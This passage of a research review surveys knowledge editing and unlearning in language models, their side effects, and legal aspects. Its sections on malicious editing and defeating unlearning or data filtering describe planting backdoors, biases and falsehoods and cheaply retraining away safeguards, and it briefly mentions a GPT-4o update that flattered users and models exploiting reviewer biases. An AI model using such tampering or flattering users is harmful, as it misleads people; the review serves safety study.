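Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation for this kind of damage. A model's activations vary a great deal in some directions and hardly at all in others. In the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that they list, the largest spread was at least four million times the smallest. They therefore measure an edit's effect in each direction separately:

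relative change = size of the shift in that direction ÷ usual size of the activation in that direction

A shift of 0.01 is only 0.1% of a quantity whose usual size is 10, but it is ten times the usual size of a quantity that is normally around 0.001. If a hundred edits each cause this shift in the same direction, the relative change is a hundred times as large.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Ren, Song and colleagues call it a falsifiable hypothesis. A direction that hardly varies may not matter to later layers. Larger relative changes correlated with worse results for ROME and, on most measures, for MEMIT, but the correlation was not significant for AlphaEdit. Even for ROME, both the changes and the damage tend to grow as edits accumulate, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing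 Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues instead link general ability to the dominant directions of a model's weight matrices, which they find highly sensitive to disturbance. Both explanations could be right, since the first concerns activations and the second concerns parameters.

Ren, Song and colleagues also tested Llama 3.1 8B after one edit, 10 edits, 100 edits and a full dataset of edits, letting the model write its own answers. ROME and MEND fell to nearly zero on every measure. With AlphaEdit, the model still gave the new answer 69.5% of the time, but scored only 8.4% on locality and 8.6% on questions that depended on the new fact.

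The locality score looks worse than it is. In the same paper, a reasoning version of Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scored only 15.5% on locality before any editing, although the paper's formula should give an unedited model 100%. AlphaEdit roughly halved that score, to 8.0%. SCR, a method that retrieves new facts from a text store and puts them in the prompt, left it at 15.5%. With SCR, the model also gave the new answer 90% of the time, compared with 46% with AlphaEdit, though retrieval generally makes answers slower.

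The paper's summary that parameter editing "consistently" damages core abilities is too broad, because AlphaEdit barely affected mathematical reasoning after 100 edits. Elsewhere, Ren, Song and colleagues write that their findings are not a wholesale rejection of such methods. A developer with many corrections to make would probably do better with retrieval, although retrieval can't delete a private fact.

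### Four reasons to worry about misuse

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in *Editing Large Language Models Poses Serious Safety Risks* that people have largely overlooked the dangers of editing. They give four reasons.

The first is that the methods suit a malicious user. Free software makes them easy to run, and most need only one example per fact. Once trained, MEND's editor network can change ten facts in a seven-billion-parameter model in under seven seconds. The edits also work well on standard tests and leave most other answers unchanged. Zhang, Yao and colleagues released EasyEdit, one of the free libraries the paper names, alongside their survey.

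Second, researchers have already shown that editing can be misused to insert backdoors, social bias and false claims into models, and to weaken models' trained refusal of harmful requests. In one study, false claims spread from edited models to unedited ones during conversations between them. The paper's overview of misuse lists only research experiments, so it doesn't show that misuse is common.

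The third reason is that model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face don't verify that the advertised training is the only change made to a model. Someone can download a model, improve its summaries of news articles, add a few political falsehoods and upload it under a similar name. This may be the strongest of the four reasons, because it applies to any kind of tampering, however well editing works.

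Finally, awareness of these risks is low. Users tend to trust fluent text, and Youssef and colleagues expect them to mistake a planted falsehood for an ordinary AI error. Studies of how credible people find AI text make this a reasonable inference, but the paper cites no experiment in which people used a maliciously edited model. Youssef and colleagues also say that the EU's AI Act covers deliberate tampering, while most other rules in force in early 2025 dealt only with training and its data, if they dealt with risks at all.

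Model editing appeals to attackers because it is precise, but some of the demonstrated harm comes from edits whose effects spread beyond their target. In one experiment, inserting a single gender-biased sentence into Llama 3 increased its bias in most other categories too. An edit that spreads this way does more harm, but it also gives testers more places to notice it.

### Whether unreliable edits make a strong weapon

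Youssef and colleagues consider the objection that editing makes models unusable, since even a single ROME edit can sometimes ruin one. They reply that newer versions of ROME avoid this problem and that other families of methods seemed free of such side effects. Later tests by Ren, Song and colleagues weaken the second claim, because MEND, which belongs to another family, also collapsed. But an attacker may need only a few edits, so a method that fails after a hundred could still be useful.

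In May 2026, Mao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *EditRisk-Bench*, tested malicious edits more systematically. Their benchmark combines 6,863 cases of misinformation, bias and unsafe behaviour from earlier datasets. These are the misinformation results for Llama 3 8B:

| Method | Gives the false answer | Gives it to related questions | Keeps unrelated answers | Reaches the conclusion that follows from the false facts |
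|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.0% | 22.1% | – | 13–16% |
| ROME | 99.1% | 58.4% | 41.7% | 21.0% |
| MEMIT | 72.1% | 38.7% | 36.8% | 16.1% |
| IKE | 60.3% | 51.5% | 64.1% | 30.1% |
| WISE | 100% | 98.6% | 100% | 47.9% |

After editing with ROME, the model almost always gives the false answer when asked directly, but it seldom uses that answer in further reasoning, and most of the unrelated answers in the test change. The unedited model already scores 22% on the false answers, possibly because the measure gives credit for partial matches. Mao and colleagues conclude that malicious editing can "reliably" induce incorrect reasoning, but the results support this much better for direct questions than for questions that need several steps.

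They also conclude that methods that work through the prompt are more effective than methods that change parameters. This conclusion depends on WISE, which they count as a prompt method but Ren, Song and colleagues classify as one that adds parameters. IKE does work through the prompt, and it planted fewer false answers than ROME in all three models. WISE's scores also may not carry over to other settings, since its single edits succeeded only 8% of the time in Ren, Song and colleagues' tests on the reasoning model.

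Mao and colleagues report that plausible updates are easier to insert than claims that contradict known facts. With ROME, Llama 3 8B reached the intended conclusion for 45.6% of updates and 21.0% of contradictions. But 62% of the contradiction questions needed at least three steps of reasoning, compared with 24% of the update questions, so the gap may be partly because the contradiction questions were harder.

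Their results for GPT-4 should be interpreted differently because they all come from edits made through the prompt, which do not change the model itself. One such method led GPT-4 to the intended conclusion 69.5% of the time, but an attacker would have to control what goes into the prompt to use it.

To test how easily someone might notice an edit, Mao and colleagues made five edits in a row and reran general tests. After ROME edits that inserted misinformation, Llama 3 8B's score fell from 62.2% to 61.1% on yes-or-no questions and from 85.2% to 83.9% on judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its score on school mathematics stayed at 99.6%, but that is surprisingly high for a model of this size, which casts some doubt on the test. A general benchmark would probably miss a handful of edits. Questions close to the edited fact might reveal them, since ROME scored low on leaving unrelated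 answers unchanged, but the tester would have to know which facts to ask about.

Two other weaknesses limit what an attacker can achieve. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* showed that edits tend to fail on negated questions. Ren, Song and colleagues found that a reasoning model can start with the edited answer and then return to its old knowledge while reasoning. Editing therefore seems good enough to plant a few false answers to predictable questions, but poor at making a model answer consistently as if something false were true. Such a tool is more useful to an attacker than to a developer, because an attacker can try several edits and publish only those that work, while a developer needs every correction to hold.

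### Whether fine-tuning already allows the same harm

Youssef and colleagues also discuss the objection that editing creates no new risk, since unedited models can already be biased, contain backdoors and produce misinformation. They reply that edits can be more targeted, and that methods for detecting bias and misinformation often look for broad patterns, which a precise edit may not produce. Some edits do produce broad patterns, as the spread of bias in Llama 3 shows.

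Like editing, fine-tuning lets an attacker choose what to insert. In Meng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on a single fact worked as reliably as ROME, though it disturbed similar facts more. Youssef and colleagues therefore overstate the difference when they estimate that changing one fact takes thousands of examples with full fine-tuning, hundreds with LoRA and only one with ROME. In Mao and colleagues' test of five edits, fine-tuning a model on misinformation changed its general scores about as little as ROME did. Editing makes this kind of tampering easier and more precise, but hardly makes a new kind of harm possible. Checks at model-sharing sites would therefore need to cover every kind of change, as Youssef and colleagues also recommend.

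They also address the objection that the danger is small because most people use commercial models such as ChatGPT, whose developers control the parameters. They reply that some journalists and privacy-conscious organisations prefer models they can run themselves, and that a journalist's articles can reach millions of readers who never used the model. An employee with access could also tamper with a commercial model.

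### Detecting and reversing edits

Researchers can train a simple classifier to distinguish edited facts from unedited ones, using the model's activations and output probabilities. It works best on locate-and-edit methods such as ROME. Youssef and colleagues report that edits made with MALMEN, a method similar to MEND, are harder to detect, especially when the facts tested differ from those used to train the classifier. Detectors in *EditRisk-Bench* also generalised poorly to editing methods they had not been trained on. In practice, the classifier judges one fact at a time, so the user has to think of the right question to find an edit.

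Youssef and colleagues would prefer a tool that examines a model's parameters and identifies whether someone edited it and which facts changed. They also suggest training models so that unauthorised edits ruin them, while trusted developers can still make edits with a private key, and giving badges to publishers who declare their edits. A malicious publisher could leave an edit out of the declaration, however, and a training log would not prove the declaration complete, because Thudi and colleagues showed that developers can forge one.

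When Youssef and colleagues wrote their paper, reversal worked only for IKE, which makes its edits in the prompt. Mao and colleagues still describe parameter edits as difficult to reverse without the original model, but the two reversal papers discussed earlier suggest otherwise, at least for ROME-style changes. The researchers in those experiments had made the edits themselves, whereas someone who downloads an unfamiliar model doesn't know whether it contains any. Better reversal would help that person remove a planted falsehood, but it could also help an attacker undo a developer's edit meant to hide a private fact or prevent harmful answers.

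### How much the surveys say about misuse

In their discussion of toxicity, Zhang, Yao and colleagues mention in one sentence that researchers have used editing to insert backdoors, then return to methods for making answers safer. Their survey first appeared in January 2024, before most of the misuse studies that Youssef and colleagues cite, which explains much of the imbalance.

It can't explain the same imbalance in Salehoof and colleagues' survey from August 2025. They give BiasEdit, FAST and DINM a paragraph each, but cover malicious editing in two sentences under future directions. One names bias, misinformation and backdoors as risks, and the other calls for ways to verify, audit and certify edited models. Neither cites a study, so readers have no source to check how serious the risk is. Youssef and colleagues have the opposite imbalance, since they mention only in passing that editing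 can be used benevolently to remove sensitive data.

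## Hazardous knowledge: the safety reviews

Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify than a personal fact such as a birthday, because no single document teaches a model how to make a virus more dangerous. Few people will spend money to recover a birthday that a model has forgotten, but the people a developer most wants to keep from hazardous knowledge will try the hardest to recover it. Reviews for safety researchers therefore focus less on whether a model resembles the retrained reference and more on what a determined user could still do with it.

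*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, from January 2025, is the most influential statement of the problem. Barez and colleagues call privacy and legal compliance the "most viable application" of unlearning, because such requests concern specific, identifiable data. They consider it relatively straightforward to remove the effect of particular training examples, and harder to remove general knowledge that many examples share. The hardest cases are knowledge whose safety depends on the user, and abilities that arise when knowledge combines with skills such as reasoning. Nobody can trace those abilities to particular examples, so it is unclear what a developer should remove.

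They base this ranking on reasoning, not on an experiment that compares the two kinds of task. The ranking is only relative, since a birthday that appears on 100 pages is also hard to remove. Their case against relying on unlearning to control capabilities has four premises, some better supported than others.

### Rebuilding an ability from harmless parts

After unlearning, a model might still work out how to make a dangerous chemical from ordinary chemistry, or reconstruct a software attack from basic programming concepts. Barez and colleagues consider this an inherent limit of unlearning, because developers want the model to keep this general knowledge. They argue this without an experiment showing an unlearned model doing it.

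Later evidence is mixed. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, cite research suggesting that language models are surprisingly good at inferring general knowledge from information scattered across their training data. They list as an open question whether unsafe abilities can emerge from data that a safety filter has approved.

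Two experiments with filtered training data are more reassuring. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text related to biological threats before training. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed medical content but tried to keep the rest of biology. The resulting models did no better than guessing on some tests of the missing subject, so they could not work out those answers from what else they had learned. But the largest of these models had only 6.9 billion parameters, and the tests consisted mostly of short questions. A much stronger model that can reason at length is more likely to work out the missing knowledge.

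### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Details of a software vulnerability help both an attacker and the engineer fixing it, so removing those details from a model deprives both of them. Barez and colleagues therefore think such dual-use knowledge needs controls that depend on who is asking.

This premise follows largely from the nature of the subjects, and experiments confirm that removing hazardous knowledge can weaken harmless knowledge in the same fields. RMU, which scrambles a model's internal activity on hazardous text, also badly damaged one model's knowledge of ordinary virology and computer security.

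Barez and colleagues add that removing knowledge can create blind spots. A model that no longer understands a type of vulnerability may fail to notice it in new code. Rathi and Radford found a mild version of this problem when they tested whether a simple classifier could identify medical words from a model's activations. The classifier worked almost as well on models trained without medical text as on an unfiltered model, but it had trouble distinguishing neurology from infectious disease in the filtered models. A developer could probably teach such a model to avoid medicine altogether, but not to treat some parts of medicine as more dangerous than others.

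### Testing every way of asking

Before accepting that a model has lost a dangerous ability, Barez and colleagues want evidence that the knowledge stays inaccessible in new contexts, over long interactions and under attack. They also want testers to check whether the model can rebuild the ability indirectly. Of the four premises, this one has the strongest experimental support, because the relearning experiments recovered knowledge from models that had passed ordinary tests.

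As a matter of logic, no set of tests can cover every way of asking, so a new attack may always succeed where the old ones failed. For example, Liu and colleagues note in *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that unlearning with English examples doesn't guarantee the same result in other languages. The problem isn't specific to unlearning. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks on filtered models show only the minimum an attacker could achieve.

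Tests can also make a model look more knowledgeable than it is. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions in WMDP, above the 25% expected from guessing. They dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868 of the 1,273. They also made a version that never shows the model the options together, so it can't compare them.

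### Clashes with other safeguards

The fourth premise, that unlearning can interfere with other safety measures, has the least support. Barez and colleagues suggest that a model made to forget weapons knowledge might develop new synthesis routes that are harder to detect. They also suggest that repeated unlearning and retraining might make a model resist later changes, and that combining several safety techniques might damage its performance more than each would alone. They mostly assert these effects without demonstrating them.

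Rathi and Radford tested the related worry that a model may need to know about a dangerous subject to refuse questions about it. They trained chat models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. A model whose training text had its medical words blanked out refused new health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. A model whose training text had whole medical documents removed did much worse, refusing ordinary requests almost as often as health questions.

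O'Brien and colleagues combined filtering with circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal activity on harmful text. The combination resisted several attacks better than either safeguard did alone. These results show that safeguards can reinforce each other, but they don't refute Barez and colleagues, who were writing about unlearning after training.

### The more hopeful reviews

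Liu and colleagues, whose survey first appeared in February 2024, expect unlearning to become a central part of maintaining language models. One reason is that it needs only examples of bad answers, which a company can collect from user complaints or its own testers. The usual way to make a chatbot behave well requires examples of good answers, which often means hiring people. They also think unlearning could counter backdoors and jailbreaks, but they argue this mainly by analogy with its success as a defence in other kinds of machine learning.

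They know that forgotten knowledge can return, so they propose including an attacker in the training. One process makes the model forget while another searches for ways to bring the knowledge back. Much of their optimism is about what unlearning could become, since they leave robustness and certification to future research. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist at MIT, co-wrote both this survey and the one by Barez and colleagues, which suggests that the two differ more in emphasis than in substance. Barez and colleagues also see some promise in unlearning. For instance, they suggest making a model forget what it knows about its own training and evaluation, such as the biases of its human reviewers, in case it learns to exploit them.

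In their 2026 survey on cyber defence, Shankar and colleagues call unlearning a "corrective control". It lets a developer respond after a model has learned something harmful, but it doesn't prevent the model from learning it. This is an advantage when a developer discovers a problem in a finished model, because it is then too late to change the training data.

How much protection this gives depends on the attacker. Shankar and colleagues distinguish between people who can only send prompts, people who also know something about the model's design or how it was unlearned, and people who have its parameters. They compare the usual benchmarks to a security test that checks whether a door is locked but never tries to pick the lock. They say that true forgetting, the level they require for hazardous knowledge, would hold even against someone with the parameters. That claim goes too far, because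 an attacker who has the parameters and a copy of a text can train the model on it, even if the model has never seen it before.

### Filtering the material out before training

A developer can filter hazardous text out of the training data instead of removing the knowledge afterwards. If the filter catches everything, the resulting model is the retrained reference. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

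The filter has two stages. The first checks each document for terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 scientific documents related to biological threats. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, stay in the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier selects which of the remaining documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much computation as training the model.

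For their main models, however, they chose to remove too much rather than too little. In the main phase of training, they dropped every document that the blocklist caught, 8.42% of the total, although many were harmless. In a final phase on higher-quality text, the stricter version did the same, while the milder version used the classifier.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biology. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. Earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid circuit breaking, had no effect on the filtered models' hazardous knowledge, as one would expect if they had never learned it.

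Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on biology abstracts and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models answered well. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no defence withstood an attack that combined further training with the abstracts. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right document for the model could also read it themselves. But the model could still help if it can explain a paper that the person wouldn't understand.

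They also tried training models on false biology, hoping to make the true version harder to learn. This training gave no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions.

Filtering has other limits. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no chat training. Filtering also seems to work better for knowledge than for behaviour, since models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers. Results also vary with the implementation. Casper and colleagues cite a study that found filtering ineffective in gpt-oss, which OpenAI released publicly. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that developers already exclude some viral data when training biology models such as Evo 2, but that later training on the missing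 genomes can improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities.

*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) adds a political objection, warning that the same filters can remove historical events or unwelcome opinions. Someone who manipulates public data could also affect other companies' models without those companies knowing.

### Finer filters and other designs

Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents, so a mostly harmless page could stay in the training data without its medical passages. They used medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge because their models, with up to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to have dangerous abilities.

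Their headline figure is a 7,000-fold slowdown. It means that an unfiltered model would need only one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model. The figure for document filtering was about 30. Neither number is the cost of an attack, which they measured separately by training each model on medical text until it caught up with the unfiltered one:

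| Safeguard in the 1.8-billion-parameter model | Training text needed to undo it, relative to RMU |
|---|---|
| RMU after training | 1 |
| Removing whole documents | 1.5 |
| Showing medical tokens but not learning to predict them | 3 |
| Replacing medical tokens with a blank | 13 |

Document filtering was only slightly more durable than RMU here, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found it more than ten times as durable as other post-training safeguards. One study tested how well models predicted medical text, while the other tested their answers to questions about hazardous biology. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that filtering is generally ten times as durable. Larger models also needed less training to catch up relative to their original training, although this decline was steeper with RMU.

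Two other methods change the training process. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes how to direct a subject such as biology into its own set of parameters, which the developer can then remove. This method handles mislabeled documents better than filtering does. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filter the data and also run gradient ascent on the unwanted subject during training. In a model with one billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone. Gradient ascent has a poor record on finished models, so the timing may matter a great deal. Glarou and Jaggi, like Rathi and Radford, used medicine as a substitute for hazardous knowledge. Stronger suppression also comes with worse performance on the text the model should keep.

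### How much resistance is enough

The strongest case for unlearning is that it can be useful without being permanent. A safeguard that makes misuse slower, more expensive or easier to notice will stop some people, even if an expert could undo it. Whether unlearning does this depends on the attacker's access and resources.

A company that keeps its model behind an interface can correct mistakes after release. Casper and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI withdrew after testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. For such a company, unlearning is probably good enough as one layer of defense if it withstands persistent questioning long enough for the company to notice. In O'Brien and colleagues' prompt-only tests, circuit breaking did about as well as filtering, but a company that sells fine-tuning needs a higher standard.

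An interface also lets developers give users different levels of access, which is needed for dual-use knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest pairing a filtered model with a database of sensitive material that only trusted users can search. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) proposes keeping the knowledge in the model but releasing it only after a special marker, which the company's software inserts and users can't. If the model's parameters were public, anyone could insert the marker.

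Publishing the parameters removes most of these protections and can't be undone. Casper and colleagues write that enough training on enough data can defeat any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make removing them sufficiently difficult. One person who disables a model's safeguards can share the result with everyone else, and people have already shared thousands of such models online. The safeguards therefore have to be hard enough to remove that they stop the most capable person likely to try, and they achieve little if an equally good model without safeguards is available.

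By that standard, 300 million tokens is not a lot, as O'Brien and colleagues admit. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two specialised chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent. They expect obtaining suitable text to be the main obstacle, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, but they don't know how good an attacker's text would have to be. A little harmless text can be enough to undo current unlearning methods, so these methods don't create that obstacle and make misusing a model with public parameters only slightly harder.

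## What the law asks and what unlearning can show

Papers on unlearning often open by saying that developers need it to comply with the law. In December 2024, Cooper and colleagues found 810 arXiv papers on the subject, 106 of which mentioned the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or the right to be forgotten in their abstracts. Whether unlearning can satisfy the law depends on what the law requires of a trained model, which is still in dispute, and on what a developer can prove about the model after unlearning.

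### The right to erasure

Article 17 of the GDPR lets people require a company to erase their personal data "without undue delay" in certain cases, such as when the company no longer needs the data, processed it unlawfully, or relied on consent that the person has since withdrawn. Exceptions include legal obligations and some kinds of research. A company that has made the data public must also take reasonable steps to tell others who process it about the request.

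The article doesn't mention trained models. Cooper and colleagues note that unlearning researchers often take it to cover both the training examples and any model trained on them, but they consider this reading very debatable. Taken to its limit, it would let one person force a company to delete a model trained on thousands of people's data, which they consider too broad. On a much narrower reading, the company would only have to delete the woman's page from its files, even if the model still gave her birthday.

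The answer depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), issued by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, at the request of the Irish authority, concludes that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, because the data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters. A model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant risk that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain it through queries. Authorities have to judge this case by case. They should consider every means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, including the time and money required, and the possibility that outsiders get direct access to the model.

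A model can be equivalent to a retrained one and still fail this test, or the reverse. A model retrained without one of the woman's 100 pages meets the retraining standard, but it isn't anonymous if it still outputs her birthday. If the page made the original model slightly better at writing biographies, and nobody can extract a fact about her or anyone else from that model, then it differs from the retrained reference but could still count as anonymous.

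*Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees* (2025) accordingly argues that the law requires less than most unlearning research tries to achieve. The paper holds that a company can satisfy the right to be forgotten by anonymising personal data, because the data is then no longer personal. This fits the EDPB's opinion, but anonymity is a demanding standard for a language model. The risk of identification has to be insignificant for every person in the training data, so making a model forget one person would not make it anonymous.

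Recovery tests could also have a legal use under the opinion. If a little further training or ordinary compression brings back a person's details, and anyone can download the model, a regulator could reasonably treat that as a likely means of extraction. Knowledge editing may not solve the problem either, because the EDPB counts inaccurate information that a model infers about a person as personal data. An edited model that gives the woman a false birthday could therefore still be processing data about her.

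The opinion mentions unlearning as one of several safeguards for companies that rely on "legitimate interest" as their legal basis for using data. Such a company must show that people's rights don't outweigh its interest. It can strengthen its case by investigating complaints about memorised data and trying unlearning techniques, or by using methods that "attempt to remove or suppress" personal data after training. The EDPB describes these as measures beyond what the law requires, although some may be mandatory in particular cases. The Irish authority's four questions did not cover how to carry out an erasure request on a trained model.

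### How the surveys handle the law

In their September 2026 survey, Xu and colleagues cite a €15 million fine that Italy's privacy authority imposed on OpenAI in 2024. They present it as a response to concerns about models that memorise and reproduce information, and correctly add that a court later set it aside. But the case had little to do with unlearning. The judgment of the Tribunale di Roma (2026), the Court of Rome, lists what the authority had accused OpenAI of:

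- failing to notify it of a data breach in March 2023
- failing to show that it had identified a legal basis before training its models
- giving people inadequate information about how it used their data
- having no system to check users' ages
- not running an information campaign that the authority had ordered

The list doesn't include a failure to erase anyone's data from a model.

Newman (2026), in *OpenAI sees Italian court overturn €15m GDPR decision*, reported that Italy's €15m fine against OpenAI was the first against a generative AI developer under EU data protection rules. The court annulled it on 18 March 2026 because the wrong authority had imposed it. Under the GDPR, a company with a main base in the EU answers mainly to the authority in that country. Ireland's authority recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as such a base on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still open.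 The court held that Italy should then have transferred the case to Ireland.

The law firm ADVANT Nctm, in *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), notes that the court did not examine the alleged infringements. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) is therefore misleading when it describes the ruling as overturning the substance of the decision. The judgment leaves open whether OpenAI trained its models lawfully. The court did rely on an earlier EDPB opinion about changes of jurisdiction, which suggests that the EDPB's views carry weight in court. It called that opinion soft law, meaning an authoritative guide to interpretation that isn't a primary source of law.

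Ren and colleagues begin the legal background of their June 2025 paper with Executive Order 14110, which they cite as one of the forces driving interest in unlearning. President Biden issued the order in October 2023, but President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, before the paper came out. Even while it was in force, the order was only loosely connected to unlearning. Ren and colleagues stress that it called for "manageability" and "disassociability", which they link to separating personal data from its influence on a model. In the order, both words appear in the definition of privacy-enhancing technology, which has differential privacy and synthetic data among its examples but not unlearning.

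They also cite Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of general-purpose models to comply with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. Neither duty requires unlearning. Their best legal source is Article 17 of the GDPR, and they suggest that data protection laws "may demand strong guarantees of removal". If they are right, the research they review is worrying for developers, because it suggests that many methods meant to remove knowledge may only suppress it.

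Other papers make similar leaps. *Machine Unlearning: Solutions and Challenges* lists "responding to new regulations" among the uses of unlearning, although it also questions whether unlearning can guarantee the right to be forgotten. Yoon and colleagues describe equivalence to retraining as an objective motivated by compliance, but the EDPB's test of anonymity doesn't refer to a retrained model. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025) are more careful. In *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, they go through the ways unlearning might help developers comply with the AI Act and identify the legal ambiguities and current technical limits of each.

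### Five mismatches between aims and methods

*Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, which Cooper and colleagues extended from a paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, brings together specialists in machine learning, law and policy. They identify five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what the methods do:

- Suppressing outputs doesn't replace removing training data. If a training set contains illegal images of child sexual abuse, a filter on the model's outputs leaves them in the data and their influence in the model.
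- Removing training data doesn't guarantee that the output will disappear. A model retrained without a particular phone number could still generate it, because it has learned from other numbers what phone numbers look like.
- A model isn't the same thing as its outputs. A user can put details about a person in the prompt, and the model can combine them with what it learned about similar people to infer that person's health.
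- Outputs aren't the same thing as what people do with them. A model might explain one harmless chemical reaction to someone who already has the rest of the recipe for a toxic molecule.
- Unlearning can have unintended effects. Suppressing images of Spiderman may also suppress lawful parodies of him and other superheroes in similar colours.

The Spiderman example also shows why it is hard to choose what to remove. A developer could delete every copyrighted picture of him and retrain the model from scratch, which would count as perfect unlearning of those pictures. But the training data might still include holiday photographs of children in Spiderman costumes, and the new model could learn his appearance from those. If the developer deleted those too, a user could probably still get a close likeness by describing a masked acrobat in a red and blue suit with a web pattern. To prevent that,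 the developer would have to remove comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue and the human form, and the model would then be of little use for other tasks.

Cooper and colleagues support this argument with a real model, CommonCanvas. Its developers trained it only on images with Creative Commons licences, so the training set contains no unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It does contain people's own photographs, including some from Disney World. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", the model can produce a picture that a court might find too similar to the character. This is better evidence than a thought experiment because the training set left out the pictures that a copyright owner would most want removed. But it is only one example, so it doesn't show how often removal fails.

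Some of the five mismatches are more specific to unlearning than others. The mismatch between outputs and their use applies to almost any safeguard, because no change to a model can control what people do with its answers. The mismatch between removal and suppression matters more for compliance, because a developer can do what one law requires and still violate another.

### Copyright, privacy and safety

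US copyright law protects how a work expresses something, but not the facts or ideas in it. Courts ask whether a new work is "substantially similar" to the original, and no formula determines this for every kind of work. A developer therefore can't write a program that reliably identifies every infringing picture. Even an accurate measure of similarity wouldn't be enough, because fair use permits some close copying, such as in parody. Removing a work from the training data can prevent lawful uses along with unlawful ones.

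Unlearning is also weak evidence in court. Suppose an artist sues over a generated picture, and the AI company retrains its model without the artist's work. If the new model produces much the same picture, the company could argue that it didn't copy the artist. Cooper and colleagues reject this argument because other people's copies and adaptations of the work may remain in the training data. If the new picture looks different, the artist could argue that the company did copy the work. That argument is weak too, because two models trained on identical data can produce different pictures from the same prompt, so the difference might be due to chance.

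Unlearning for privacy can have three aims: deleting a person's training data, keeping that data out of the model's answers, and stopping the model from inferring new facts about the person. The aim that matters depends on the complaint. Someone who never agreed to the use of their data might be satisfied by deletion, even if the model can still infer things about them from other people's data, but someone worried about exposure needs the model to stop giving the information, wherever it came from.

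Deletion is difficult even when everyone agrees on it. If a man asks a company to remove photographs of him from an image generator's training data, the company has to decide whether to include family pictures and ones where he is in the background. It also needs software to find them all, and that software makes mistakes. There is also very little time to retrain a large model, since California gives businesses 45 days to respond to a deletion request, or 90 with an extension.

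Their conclusions about safety largely agree with the reviews of hazardous knowledge. A developer can remove some clearly dangerous items, such as the molecular structure of the smallpox virus, but not all the school chemistry from which a model could work out others. They also question a claim in the 2024 interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, written for governments, that unlearning can help remove capabilities that would aid someone making weapons. Whether a model provides such help depends partly on what its user already knows.

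### How much effort is reasonable

Cooper and colleagues doubt that unlearning will ever deliver full compliance, and advise judges and regulators to ask for reasonable best efforts instead. For example, a regulator might expect a company to remove specific data from a model and suppress related information in its outputs. If the company did both properly, the regulator wouldn't impose a massive fine merely because the model still produced something similar to that data.

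This approach has some legal support. In a 2019 ruling on how widely Google had to remove links about a person from its search results, the EU's highest court required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" people in the EU from reaching those links through a search for the person's name. Google did not necessarily have to delete the underlying data. However, courts might treat models differently, because a model can reproduce the information itself, while a search engine points to pages that other people publish. Article 17's reference to reasonable steps does not help developers much either, because it concerns telling others about a request, not the erasure itself.

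A more optimistic reply to their doubts is that the law rarely requires certainty, so a mathematical guarantee that holds with high probability might satisfy a duty of reasonable care. The EDPB's test is about likelihood, and Cooper and colleagues leave regulators to decide whether approximate removal is good enough. But the guarantee would need to limit the chance that the model reveals someone's data, and the usual one only limits how much the unlearned model differs from the retrained one.

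Suppose 60% of models retrained without the woman's page would still give her birthday because they learned it elsewhere. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.001, the limits used earlier for approximate unlearning, a certified method would have to produce a model that gives her birthday between about 56% and 64% of the time. The developer therefore couldn't reliably hide the date and still meet the guarantee. Meeting it could show that the developer had dealt properly with her page, but not that the model was safe for her. Nearly all such proofs cover only classifiers and other simpler models, so a company with a large language model usually has no guarantee to offer.

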